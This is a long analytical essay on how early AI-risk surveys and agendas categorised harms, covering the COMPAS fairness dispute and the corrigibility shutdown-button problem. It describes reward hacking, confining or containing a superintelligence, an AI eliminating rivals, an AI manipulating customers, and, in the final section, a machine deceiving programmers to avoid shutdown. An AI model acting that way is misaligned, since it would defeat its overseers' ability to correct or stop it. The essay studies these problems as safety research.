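The table's classification is better, because deleting one machine belongs, at most, in the same place as the fatal car crash on Bostrom's grid. Whether it is a harm at all depends on whether the machine has moral status, meaning that it matters for its own sake. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote that it was widely agreed that the programs of their day had none, so people could copy or delete them freely. But they argued that a machine with the same abilities and conscious experience as a person would have the same moral status, whatever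 it was made of. Yampolskiy wanted designers to avoid the problem by building machines that cannot feel anything.

In the same passage of the review, the students wrote that an AI might become a "singleton" by eliminating its competitors before they threatened it. They used this as an example of one AI killing another, but it also implies a much larger danger. Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world with a single decision-maker at the top. An AI in that position could permanently determine humanity's future, which would be a standard example of an existential risk.

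"Unpredictable outcomes" is also a puzzling entry because it describes how little anyone knows about a result, whereas Bostrom's grid measures how bad the result would be. The students wrote that AI might drastically change human culture, lifestyle and chances of survival, but only the last clearly belongs under an existential heading. They added that machine ethics cannot guarantee a good outcome and that strict safety engineering might limit an AI to yes-or-no answers.

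Yampolskiy tried to show that such an AI could still be useful by proposing a protocol for "safe questions". Suppose a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, each would take about three years to develop and test, and there is no reason to prefer either. The scientist asks a confined superintelligence which to try first. The answer fits into a single bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message. A person could have found the right cure without help, so bad advice would delay the scientist by about three years at most. The protocol limits the damage from any one answer, but it excludes every question that people could not answer themselves, and those questions are the main reason to want a superintelligence.

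### Liability, inequality and manipulation

The review also classifies liability differently in its text and its table. The text treats it as a non-existential risk, with the example of a robot nanny that malfunctions while the parents are away. Meek and colleagues thought that holding manufacturers responsible would encourage them to build safer robots. The table puts "liability and negligence" under AI technology itself, although the harm in the example is to the child. PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of AI risks, lists a passage on legal responsibility from the review under governance failure.

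The text covers ten non-existential topics and relies on Hibbard for four of them: manipulation of society, inequality, surveillance and errors in automated trading. The table assigns inequality and manipulation to domain-specific AI, but Hibbard was writing mainly about machines more intelligent than people. In his main example, a company called Omniscience gives everyone an electronic companion, and its central AI learns a model of how each customer influences the others. The chief executive cannot understand the model and tells the AI to maximise profits. The AI might then start a public movement against regulating AI, make people addicted to their companions, and shift the blame for any harm onto somebody else. Nobody intends this, and people might never discover the cause.

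Hibbard's account of inequality has a simple mathematical core. An AI that serves a group of people could rate each possible outcome like this:

rating = sum over all people of (weight of the person × value the person gives the outcome)

The weights add up to one. An AI that serves humanity can give everyone the same weight. One that serves a company's owners might base each owner's weight on the number of shares they hold and give everyone else zero, and in the extreme case one person has a weight of one. Such an AI would have a reason to watch the rest of humanity, since knowing more about other people would help it serve its owners. Hibbard also expected wealth to buy intelligence and intelligence to produce more wealth, until people with ordinary minds had no say in the future.

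Hibbard did not claim that all this was certain, and he allowed that the most intelligent minds might look after everyone else or let them perish. But an inequality that could never be reversed might be a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, even if nobody starved. The students had reduced the test to whether a risk was global and terminal. They left out the part of Bostrom's definition about lost potential, and "terminal" is easy to read as "fatal". The full definition would have given them reason to consider listing inequality, manipulation and surveillance as existential risks.

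The students' sorting seems to follow the source of each harm more closely than its severity, so the same kinds of harm appear in both categories. Three of the four existential headings come from one short section of Yampolskiy's paper, in which he argued that AGI research is unethical. Everything the students took from Sharkey is on the non-existential list. For example, a killing machine is listed as an existential risk where it illustrates a sentence by Yampolskiy, and as a non-existential risk where it comes from Sharkey.

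That sentence was also much broader than the students' use of it. Yampolskiy wrote that a machine should never be in a position to end a human life or to make "any other non-trivial ethical or moral judgment concerning people". Deciding who gets a mortgage is surely such a judgement, so if the heading "unethical decision-making" covered everything in the sentence, one unfair loan refusal would count as an existential risk.

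### No entry for discrimination

Neither the two lists nor the table includes algorithms that discriminate by race or sex. The students cited the chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky that opens with a clear example, the mortgage program, but only to support the statement that nobody had yet built an AGI.

The students did discuss loans, but under privacy. They asked whether a human should take part in decisions that use private data, and wanted an AI to be able to give reasons for its decisions. Their table also includes transparency, and elsewhere they mentioned the danger that someone might trick an airport luggage scanner, another example from the chapter's opening pages. The review therefore includes the remedy that Bostrom and Yudkowsky proposed for the mortgage program, but not the racial discrimination that prompted it. The unequal treatment that the students discussed was between rich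 and poor, or between humans and machines.

Timing partly explains the omission, since ProPublica published its investigation of risk scores in May 2016 and the latest date in the students' bibliography is in February of that year. But Google had apologised for its photo labels before the class began. The two-way split also made the omission hard to notice, because a category defined as everything that is not existential has no subcategories to show what is missing. If the students had divided non-existential harms by type or by who suffers them, they would have been more likely to ask where unfair treatment belonged.

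### What the categories did for the advice

Meek and colleagues wrote in their abstract that their recommendations might help to mitigate existential risks to humanity. They made six:

- National and international ethics committees should develop standards, alongside regulation like that of the pharmaceutical industry.
- Organizations that do AI research should set up advisory boards to oversee their projects.
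- Managers should learn to assess technologies and manage risks.
- Engineers and researchers should receive training in ethics.
- Developers should make AI systems secure.
- A general-purpose AI that makes its own decisions should have a failsafe to stop it if people lose control, with clear rules about who may use it.

None of these depends on whether a risk is existential. The same ethics committee could discuss both face recognition and human extinction. The failsafe depends on the other division, between general and narrow AI, but the students restricted it too much. The most concrete harm in their paper is a trading company's loss of $440 million through errors in a narrow trading program. The company was Knight Capital, whose software sent millions of unwanted orders to the market in 45 minutes while processing 212 small ones. A quick way to stop the program would have saved most of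 the money.

The recommendations came largely from a separate exercise, common in business schools, that sorted the issues into political, economic, social and technological factors. This exercise included the paper's plainest statement of human extinction, that self-improving systems might decide people are obsolete and "eradicate us". The students listed this as a political factor, alongside the question of who is responsible when an autonomous car hits someone. By the time they wrote their advice, they had mixed existential and non-existential risks again.

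Yampolskiy had proposed a board of experts who would classify each research proposal by whether it concerned a system for a limited domain or might lead to full AGI. Proposals of the second kind could lose their funding or be banned, unless they were about safety. Meek and colleagues described this idea in their review, but the advisory boards they recommended have no such rule. Yampolskiy's board would at least have treated the two kinds of research differently, though it would have missed the problem with the mortgage program and approved it as ordinary narrow AI.

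The students' own division should have changed their advice at two points. They took the idea from a textbook by Frederick Betz that ethics becomes a concern after engineers have developed a technology and are ready to sell it. They also suggested that organizations use a four-step cycle from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology: frame a risk, assess it, respond to it and monitor the results. A company can handle privacy this way because it can learn from one breach how to prevent the next. Bostrom separated existential risks because people can't learn from the first one. Hibbard similarly argued that people can correct bad political decisions but probably not a bad decision in the development of AI. The students nevertheless applied the cycle to AI in general and thought it might manage the risks without interrupting research.

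The students ended by listing five gaps in the literature. AI researchers did not draw enough on fields such as technology management, and work on AI ethics was spread across many disciplines under many names. Scholars had not evaluated recent law on autonomous vehicles, many technical problems remained, and managers had few concrete recommendations. Only the gap about vehicle law falls mainly under one of the two categories. The technical gap falls under both, since the students saw the disagreement between machine ethics and safety engineering as a sign of how much was unsolved, and they suggested both approaches for robot soldiers and for robot nannies. They also asked whether building knowledge of child psychology into a robot nanny would be machine ethics or safety engineering, but did not answer.

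## How other surveys and research agendas divided the field

Meek and colleagues divided the risks of AI mainly by severity, but other writers of the period often divided them differently. Bostrom and Yudkowsky arranged their 2014 chapter by kind of system, from narrow programs to machines of roughly human intelligence and then to superintelligence. The Asilomar principles, 23 guidelines from a January 2017 conference in California, fall into three groups, "Research Issues", "Ethics and Values" and "Longer-Term Issues". New Atlas' *Move over Asimov* reports that each principle needed the agreement of 90% of the scientists.

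Four documents from 2015 and 2016 go into more detail. They overlap a good deal, but they use different criteria for what to include, so they don't all put privacy, fairness and liability in the same place.

### Remedies for catastrophe

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) cited more than 300 works on AGI and how to keep it from causing a disaster. Kaj Sotala worked at MIRI, and Roman Yampolskiy had already proposed the "safety engineering" that the Portland students discussed. On the first page, they wrote that AGIs might outcompete people for jobs, but that their survey was instead about AGIs that cause a catastrophe by acting in ways their makers did not intend.

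"Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk: A Survey" defines a risk as catastrophic if it could seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill at least ten million people. This threshold is much lower than Bostrom's, since he considered even a conventional world war endurable for humanity. But the survey's definition of existential risk is narrower than his, covering only threats of human extinction.

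The requirement that the harm be unintended excludes at least as much as the death-toll requirement does. Sotala and Yampolskiy acknowledged that AGI could give its owners overwhelming military, economic or political power, and that this could be catastrophic in some scenarios. They set those scenarios aside to concentrate on AGIs that do harm even though their owners mean well. Hibbard's army of obedient robots would therefore fall outside the survey, no matter how many people it killed.

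The survey returns to jobs on the next page, in the first of its two arguments for taking AGI seriously. An AGI would make automation much cheaper because it could learn new jobs without a redesign. As AGIs took over more of the work, people would gradually come to depend on them, as the Portland students also described. Competition for jobs is thus one of the steps towards catastrophe, although Sotala and Yampolskiy had introduced it as a separate problem.

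Some economists would reply that AGIs could still gain from trading with people, even if people were much worse workers. Sotala and Yampolskiy answered with the example of British horses. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 but fewer than two million by 1924, after the internal combustion engine had spread. The horses that lost their jobs could always have kept them at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have covered their feed.

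The second argument is that AGIs might suddenly become far more numerous or intelligent. Progress could look manageable for years before this happened. If machines do their share of the research almost instantly, only the human share takes time. Research then goes twice as fast as without machines if people still do half the work, and 100 times as fast if they do 1% of it. The speed matters for the survey because many remedies, such as gradually adapting the law, work only if there is time to correct mistakes.

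Sotala and Yampolskiy sorted the remedies into three groups. Societal action is what governments and other institutions might do, from regulating research to banning it. External constraints restrict an AGI from outside, for instance by confining it to a computer without internet access. Internal constraints are features of the AGI's design, such as a goal of learning what people value and acting on it.

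Sotala and Yampolskiy also count doing nothing as a societal response, and they argue against it by comparing AGI with asteroids. If an asteroid large enough to threaten civilization hits the Earth once in 100,000 years, the chance in any century is about 0.1%, and people still think the danger worth studying. They thought AGI was considerably more likely than that to arrive within a century. This is a fair argument for some research, but astronomers can model how often asteroids hit the Earth, whereas forecasts of AGI came largely from experts whose predictions Sotala and Yampolskiy themselves considered unreliable.

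Sorting remedies instead of risks means that nobody has to rate the severity of each harm. It also shows which remedies depend on others. For example, if governments passed laws for AGIs to obey, people could not enforce them for long against machines that were becoming much more powerful than humans. Other AGIs would have to enforce the laws, and those AGIs would need safe motives. Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that it was better to work on safe design first.

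Their conclusion makes sense for machines that can defy a court, but it gets the order wrong for the mortgage program, since a judge can tell the bank to stop using the program long before anyone knows how to design a fair one.

The survey leaves out most work on narrow AI. In a footnote, Sotala and Yampolskiy described two separate communities that studied moral decisions by machines, one concerned with advanced AGIs and the other with current applications. They omitted papers from the second that seemed too focused on narrow systems, including most discussions of military robots. They still used examples of narrow AI as evidence, such as the 2010 "flash crash", a stock market collapse to which automated trading contributed, and automatic defence systems that malfunctioned and killed people.

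### Short-term and long-term research

The research agenda attached to the Future of Life Institute's open letter has the clearest division by time. Its first half lists short-term priorities and its second half lists long-term ones. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote the agenda, and *AI Magazine* published it later in 2015.

"Long-term" refers to a level of ability rather than a date. The second half is about systems that can learn as broadly as people do and outperform them at most cognitive tasks. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark argued that research was worth a modest investment as long as the probability of such systems was not negligible, just as a homeowner buys fire insurance. They did not claim that such systems were likely soon. To show that experts can be too confident that something is impossible, they cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear energy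 "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

The insurance comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a homeowner knows roughly how often houses burn down and what the policy will pay. A government funding research on superintelligence doesn't know how likely the danger is or whether the research will help.

The short-term half covers economics, law and ethics, and computer science. The computer science consists of four problems: verification, validity, security and control.

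Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements. A proof of this kind has the form:

If the environment satisfies φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies ψ.

Here φ stands for the assumptions about the world and ψ for the requirements. For a self-driving car, φ might be that the brakes work and the cameras can see any pedestrian within 50 metres, and ψ might be that the car stops before it hits a pedestrian. Even with a flawless proof, the car can still kill someone. In fog, φ is false, so the proof guarantees nothing. If the engineers forgot about cyclists, the car can satisfy ψ and still run one over.

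Validity is the problem of avoiding unwanted results in a system that meets its formal requirements. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark illustrated it with a robot vacuum cleaner that has to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container. The robot will repeatedly dump and clean up the same dirt. This behaviour satisfies the requirement perfectly, but the requirement should have described a clean floor instead of an amount of dirt. Engineers cannot remove this kind of error with another proof, because they have no formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirement against.

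Security means preventing unauthorized people from manipulating the system, and control means that people can still intervene after it has started to operate. All four problems return in the long-term half of the agenda, in a harder form:

| Problem | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving that a car's software meets its safety requirements | Proving that a system stays safe after rewriting itself many times |
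| Validity | A vacuum cleaner that collects the same dirt repeatedly | A powerful system that misapplies a human concept in a new situation |
| Security | Detecting intruders and malicious software | Containing an AI that may itself be the attacker |
| Control | Handing a car back to its driver | Changing the goals of a system that has a reason to resist |

The repetition suggests that some of the same research could help with both present and future systems. Better methods for proving software correct, for example, would probably remove many bugs from both. But some long-term problems differ in kind from the short-term ones. The logician Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent mathematical system that can express ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A machine that relied only on formal proofs would therefore have trouble approving a successor that reasons the same way. Making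 a car safer does not require solving this problem, and Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote that it was not clear whether it could be solved.

The long-term half of Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's agenda has no sections on economics, law, ethics or privacy. This is hard to justify, because a machine that outperformed people at most cognitive tasks would presumably disrupt the labour market much more than the software of 2015 did, and it would raise more legal questions. They do mention law in this half, but to show how difficult it would be to write a body of law into a machine's goals. A reader could easily conclude that advanced AI is a matter for computer scientists and that the social effects of AI are only a present-day concern.

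The division by time also does not match a division by severity. The short-term half includes the question of whether autonomous weapons could start "accidental" wars or become the favourite tool of oppressors and terrorists. The long-term half comes closest to human extinction in a quotation from a Stanford study about whether superintelligent systems could "threaten humanity".

However, the division was convenient as a working method, because researchers who considered superintelligence a fantasy could support the first half without arguing about the second. The method also lasted. The Hastings Center's *Control and Responsible Innovation*, a later report from a project that the Future of Life Institute funded, has a part called "Addressing Nearer-Term Ethical Challenges versus Longer-Term Approaches to AI Safety". That title now also separates ethics from safety, placing ethics in the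 nearer term and safety in the longer term. Russell wrote one of the two chapters in that part.

### Accidents of any size

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) avoided dividing the subject by time. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and wrote for machine learning researchers. They defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. This definition covers both a robot breaking a vase and a superintelligence killing everyone.

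Amodei and colleagues thought that public discussion had focused too much on superintelligence. They considered such extreme scenarios unnecessary and thought they could lead to imprecise speculation. They preferred to study the failures of existing methods and expected the results to be useful against "both short- and long-term" risks.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The first two arise when the designer gives the robot the wrong objective. A robot that earns a reward only for moving a box across the room may knock over a vase on the way, which is a *negative side effect*. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but could not list everything else in the building that the robot should leave alone.

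A more general solution would be to penalize any change to the surroundings, but then the robot would also try to stop other people from changing them. The designer could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. However, "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is already carrying a heavy box.

*Reward hacking* is the second problem. If the robot earns its reward for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If the designer notices that clean offices use more bleach and rewards the robot for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. Something similar had already happened when researchers used a program that evolves electronic circuits to design one that would keep time. The program instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer.

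The third problem, *scalable oversight*, arises when the designer knows what the robot should do but cannot check its work often enough. The robot should throw away a sweet wrapper and keep a lost phone, but it cannot ask the staff about every object. Amodei and colleagues suggested letting it learn which easy-to-check signals, such as visible dirt, predict how a person would judge the room after inspecting it carefully. It would also need to learn when those signals fail, as visible dirt does if the robot hides a mess under the rug.

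The last two problems concern learning. *Safe exploration* means trying new things without causing a disaster. The robot may test different ways of mopping, for instance, but must not put a wet mop in an electrical socket. *Distributional shift* occurs when the world differs from the training data. For example, a robot that learned to clean factory floors might use chemicals that ruin an office.

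Statisticians have a partial remedy for distributional shift, which is to give each training example a weight:

weight of an example = how common such examples are in use ÷ how common they are in training

If people with a certain accent make up 20% of a speech recognition program's users but only 1% of the recordings it learned from, each of their recordings should count 20 times. This works only if the same sounds correspond to the same words in the recordings and in use, which the designers often cannot check. It also becomes unreliable when the recordings differ greatly from the users' speech, because the result depends on a few heavily weighted recordings. The speech programs of 2016 were usually overconfident about accented or noisy speech, and Amodei and colleagues wanted a system that could at least detect when it was likely to be wrong.

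Several of these problems appear in Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's agenda under validity. The vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt is an example of reward hacking, and the ruined office is a case where the assumption φ is false. The agenda treats validity twice, once for each period, whereas Amodei and colleagues treat each problem once and propose experiments that people could run immediately. Yudkowsky and his co-authors had not offered sceptical computer scientists such experiments in 2010. In one experiment, a program must move a block through a simulated room full of vases, arranged differently each time, and the researcher checks whether it learns to avoid them without instructions.

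In 2016, researchers still didn't know whether they could learn anything about a superintelligence from a program that avoids simulated vases. Amodei and colleagues argued that the failures have general causes and should get worse as systems become more complex and autonomous. This is plausible, but their examples all came from fairly simple systems, and they admitted that the risk of larger accidents was harder to judge.

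Their definition also excludes harm that somebody wants. A government surveillance system that worked exactly as planned would not be an accident, even if the result were terrible. They mentioned "abuse", such as a criminal training a program to break into websites, only as a neighbouring problem. They distinguished it from "security", which concerns attacks on a legitimate system, such as a criminal fooling a face recognition program.

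*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* became a standard reference for this narrower idea of safety. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still introduces the subject with the earlier paper's example of a cleaning robot, then contrasts that paper with a 2022 survey by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which extends "safety" to monitoring and effects on whole social systems.

### What a donation would add

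The fourth document, *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison* (Larks, 2016), compares the main organizations in the field. It is for donors who had already decided to spend their money on reducing AI risk, so it does not compare that cause with any other. Larks, a pseudonymous writer, considered papers from 2016 that had some bearing on existential risk and weighed each organization's output against its budget. MIRI spent about $1.75 million that year and the Future of Humanity Institute about $1.4 million.

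Larks asked how much each paper contributed to a relevant problem, and also whether researchers with no interest in safety would probably have written it anyway. The second question can reverse the order of two papers. Suppose that one is worth 10 points but has a 90% chance of appearing without the donor's help, while another is worth only 3 points and has a 10% chance:

first paper: 10 × (1 − 0.9) = 1 point

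second paper: 3 × (1 − 0.1) = 2.7 points

The donor should pay for the second paper, although the first is more valuable. Larks gave no such figures, and noted that nobody can directly measure how much a paper changes the risk, but the same reasoning explains several of Larks's verdicts. Larks rated MIRI's abstract mathematics very highly because hardly anyone else would have done it. Larks thought MIRI's new plan to work more on machine learning was possibly a mistake, because mainstream researchers could do that work, but conceded that they mostly had not.

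This test tends to favour work with no short-term use. A company has its own reasons to fix a speech program that misunderstands some of its customers, so a donor who follows the test will leave that problem to the company, even if the solution would also make an AGI safer. The advice may be right for an individual donor, but the list it produces is a poor guide to which research matters. The list also depends on guesses about what other people would have done.

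*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came mostly from researchers at mainstream laboratories and deliberately avoided talk of superintelligence. Larks nevertheless called it "arguably the best paper of the year", and included it because the problems it covers are relevant to existential risk, whatever the authors' reasons for writing about them. Whether research counts as work on existential risk can therefore depend as much on the reader's purpose as on the content.

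The review ends with Larks's own decision, written in a simple cipher so that readers could decide for themselves first. The decoded text recommends giving to MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, with somewhat more for MIRI, and making a smaller gift to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which had a budget of roughly $170,000. Larks disclosed a past internship at MIRI. The review praises Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's agenda as excellent but complains that much of the grant money that followed went to shorter-term projects than these donors might prefer.

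### Where privacy, fairness and liability went

All four documents mention privacy, but each treats it differently. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark describe it as a legal right that may conflict with AI's ability to interpret phone calls, emails and camera footage. Amodei and colleagues list it as a technical question about learning from sensitive data such as medical records. Larks includes two papers on differential privacy, a mathematical method for limiting what a result reveals about any one person, in the review's bibliography but never discusses them.

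Sotala and Yampolskiy used the privacy literature to assess mass surveillance as a way of policing AGI, and they treated privacy as an obstacle to it. Governments might need such surveillance to make sure that nobody was building an AGI in secret. The survey calls this ethically problematic and cites a warning that people would sabotage a system that intruded on them too much. One proposal was to edit people out of the recordings automatically. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that this could work, because researchers had repeatedly identified individuals in supposedly anonymous data.

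Russell, Dewey and Tegmark listed liability first among the legal topics in their agenda, and also asked whether existing internet law can deal with AI or whether AI needs separate treatment. Sotala and Yampolskiy discussed law mainly as a way to make AGIs respect human property, and did not consider who should compensate the victim of a faulty machine. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* has no entry for liability. Larks mentioned it once, as one of the standard tools economists use when an activity harms outsiders, but argued that campaigning for regulation would probably antagonize the AI researchers whose cooperation was essential. The bibliography also lists a paper on liability for autonomous machines, again without discussion.

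Fairness received the least attention. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark mentioned race, class and gender only in connection with automation, because the resulting inequality might follow those lines. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey mentioned racism and sexism in an argument by the philosopher Eric Dietrich, who thought that people treat each other so badly that human extinction would not matter if machines preserved humanity's good side. Larks did not discuss fairness.

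Under "Related Problems in Safety", Amodei and colleagues asked how to make sure that machine learning systems do not discriminate, cited six works, and called research on this and the neighbouring topics urgent and promising. They could also have connected fairness to their own examples. A speech program that is confidently wrong about people with a certain accent is failing under distributional shift, and it also treats those people unfairly. The paper presents accented speech purely as a technical test and does not point out that the same error can be both a safety problem and a civil rights problem. The offensive labels from Google's photo app would probably also count as an accident by the paper's definition.

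Sotala and Yampolskiy described several ways to confine a superintelligence but did not discuss who is liable for a car crash. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark covered that question and Gödel's theorem, but not the possibility that a program might reject loan applicants because of their race. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mentioned discrimination in a single line and did not mention liability. Larks explained how to choose between two institutes that studied future machines, and wrote almost nothing about the harm that existing machines were doing. None of the four works contained a worked example of discrimination like Bostrom and Yudkowsky's mortgage program.

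## What separate treatment gained: fairness and shutdown as research problems

In 2016, ProPublica's report on COMPAS, software that produced risk scores for American defendants, gave researchers who studied discrimination a real case to replace Bostrom and Yudkowsky's imaginary mortgage program. Within a year, computer scientists and statisticians had proved a theorem that grew out of the argument over COMPAS. Meanwhile, researchers who worried about superhuman AI were formulating one of their fears, that a machine would not let people switch it off, as a problem in game theory. Each group used its own methods, so the two results are a good test of what separate treatment gained.

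### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and a higher score means a higher estimated risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Broward County, Florida, used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how its reporters tested the scores. They used Florida's open-records laws to obtain two years of scores, matched names and birth dates to criminal records, and checked whom the police had arrested again within two years. They counted a score of 5 or more as higher risk. For the two largest groups, the results were:

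| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

The first row gives the false positive rate and the second the false negative rate. Both kinds of error favoured white defendants, and ProPublica concluded that the software was biased.

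Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, disagreed. Its *Response to ProPublica*, published under the product's later brand, equivant, "unequivocally rejects" the charge of racial bias. The company relied on the third row, which shows that a higher-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. A judge who sees the label therefore has little reason to treat a black defendant differently from a white one. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by the criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, also defended COMPAS, arguing that the right test was whether each score meant the same chance of reoffending in both groups. ProPublica accepted that about 60% of the higher-risk labels were correct for both groups, but replied that the incorrect ones did more harm to black defendants.

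Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, showed that ProPublica's dataset mistakenly included too many reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated among people with the same outcome. A more basic weakness is that "reoffended" means "arrested again". If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the records reflect policing as well as crime, and this affects every figure in the table.

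### Why both sides had a point

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' measures are connected by simple arithmetic:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of higher-risk labels that are correct, and FNR is the false negative rate.

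For example, the program might assess two groups of 1,000 people with reoffending rates of 50% and 30%. In both groups, it misses the same share of reoffenders (35%), and its higher-risk labels are equally reliable (60% are correct). In the first group, it correctly labels 325 of the 500 reoffenders. Since these are only 60% of its higher-risk labels, it also wrongly labels about 217 of the other 500 people, a false positive rate of 43%. In the second group, it correctly labels 195 of the 300 reoffenders and wrongly labels 130 of the other 700 people, a false positive rate of only 19%.

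An engineer could equalise the false positive rates by labelling more people in the second group as higher risk, until 43% of its non-reoffenders were also wrongly labelled. But then only 39% of that group's higher-risk labels would be correct, and the labels would be unfair by Northpointe's measure instead. In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so some gap in the error rates was unavoidable as long as the labels were equally reliable for both groups.

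Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They set three conditions. Scores should be calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend. The average score of people who reoffend should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who don't.

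A short calculation shows why these conditions conflict. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. If x is the average score of reoffenders and y is the average score of everyone else, then:

base rate = (base rate × x) + ((1 − base rate) × y)

With a base rate of 50%, x and y must add up to 1. With a base rate of 30%, 0.3x + 0.7y must equal 0.3. Only x = 1 and y = 0 satisfy both equations, and those are the averages of a program that never makes a mistake. The three conditions are therefore compatible only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate. The proof doesn't depend on who or what produces the scores, so it also applies to a parole board.

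The theorem does not settle which measure a court should use, and Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend one. Chouldechova worked out how unequal error rates could affect sentences. Suppose a higher-risk label means three years in prison and a low-risk label means one. Among defendants who would not have reoffended, ProPublica's error rates then imply that black defendants serve about five months longer, on average, than white defendants, which is the two-year difference multiplied by the 21-point gap in false positive rates. But some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets extra help, and there a mistaken higher-risk label may benefit the person who receives it.

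None of this requires a view about superintelligence. Readers could check the two lines of algebra whether they thought human extinction was the only risk worth studying or a fantasy.

### Fairness research after the theorem

Later work made the conflict more exact. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, studied scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though perhaps not for each group. They added up the differences in calibration and in average scores, weighting each by how many people it affects and how far the groups overlap. The total has a fixed size:

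total unfairness = mean squared error × (group's share of reoffenders − group's share of everyone else)

Among ProPublica's black and white defendants, black people were 66% of those who reoffended and 55% of those who did not, so the last factor is about 0.12. No program can change that figure, but one with half the squared error would have half the total unfairness. Adjusting a program without changing its accuracy only converts one kind of unfairness into another, and an adjustment that reduces accuracy adds to the total. This result is useful to a regulator, but unfairness in opposite directions cancels out in the sum, so a low total can hide two large problems.

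Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, proved that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a model as fair. If two groups' data differ at all, a model can pass every test on the list and still fail another one, though a well-chosen longer list reduces how much unfairness can remain. In 2026, researchers can therefore tell a court or a bank the trade-offs of each fairness measure, but *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) concludes that practitioners still have to choose a measure case by case.

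### A conference and a body of law

The fairness researchers had started their own workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning in December 2014, three weeks before the Puerto Rico meeting. Chouldechova presented an early version of the COMPAS result there in 2016. The workshop led to a full conference in 2018, now called FAccT, where lawyers and social scientists publish alongside computer scientists. This mix suited the subject, because reviewers at a machine learning conference might have accepted the algebra but were less likely to know how a judge uses a risk score.

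These researchers could also use existing laws. ProPublica's study depended on a public records request. In July 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing but required warnings about their limits. The court cited ProPublica's work, according to an article in the AI Incident Database that described the work as badly flawed.

European data protection law gave individuals stronger rights. The General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions that a machine makes alone. A weaker version of this rule dates from 1995. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a German agency's credit score is itself such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. Its ruling in February 2025 concerned an Austrian who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an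 automated credit check. The court held that people in this position can demand an understandable explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. Both rulings would have helped the rejected mortgage applicant in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example.

Liability law has moved more slowly. A 2024 EU directive treats software as a product, so a person injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation without proving negligence. The directive covers death, injury and property damage, but not discrimination or a breach of privacy alone. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make other AI claims easier to prove, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

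### Corrigibility

No comparable law or data existed for machines that resist shutdown, because in 2015 nobody had built one. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) starts by observing that people could stop any AI of the time and modify it as they liked. A more capable system might interfere with such attempts. A machine that maximises some goal will usually achieve more of it by staying on, so it has a reason to prevent its shutdown even if nobody designed it to preserve itself.

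Soares and colleagues called an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or turn it off. They studied a machine with a shutdown button and listed five requirements for its goal:

- It should give the machine a reason to shut down when someone presses the button.
- It should give the machine no reason to prevent the press.
- It should give the machine no reason to cause the press.
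- Any new machines it builds should obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise, the machine should do its normal job as well as it can.

The obvious solution is to reward the machine for working while the button is unpressed and for shutting down once someone presses it, but the size of the shutdown reward is difficult to set. Suppose normal work is worth 10 points and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. The machine can change that chance to either 10% or 90% by deceiving them, but it loses one point's worth of work by doing so.

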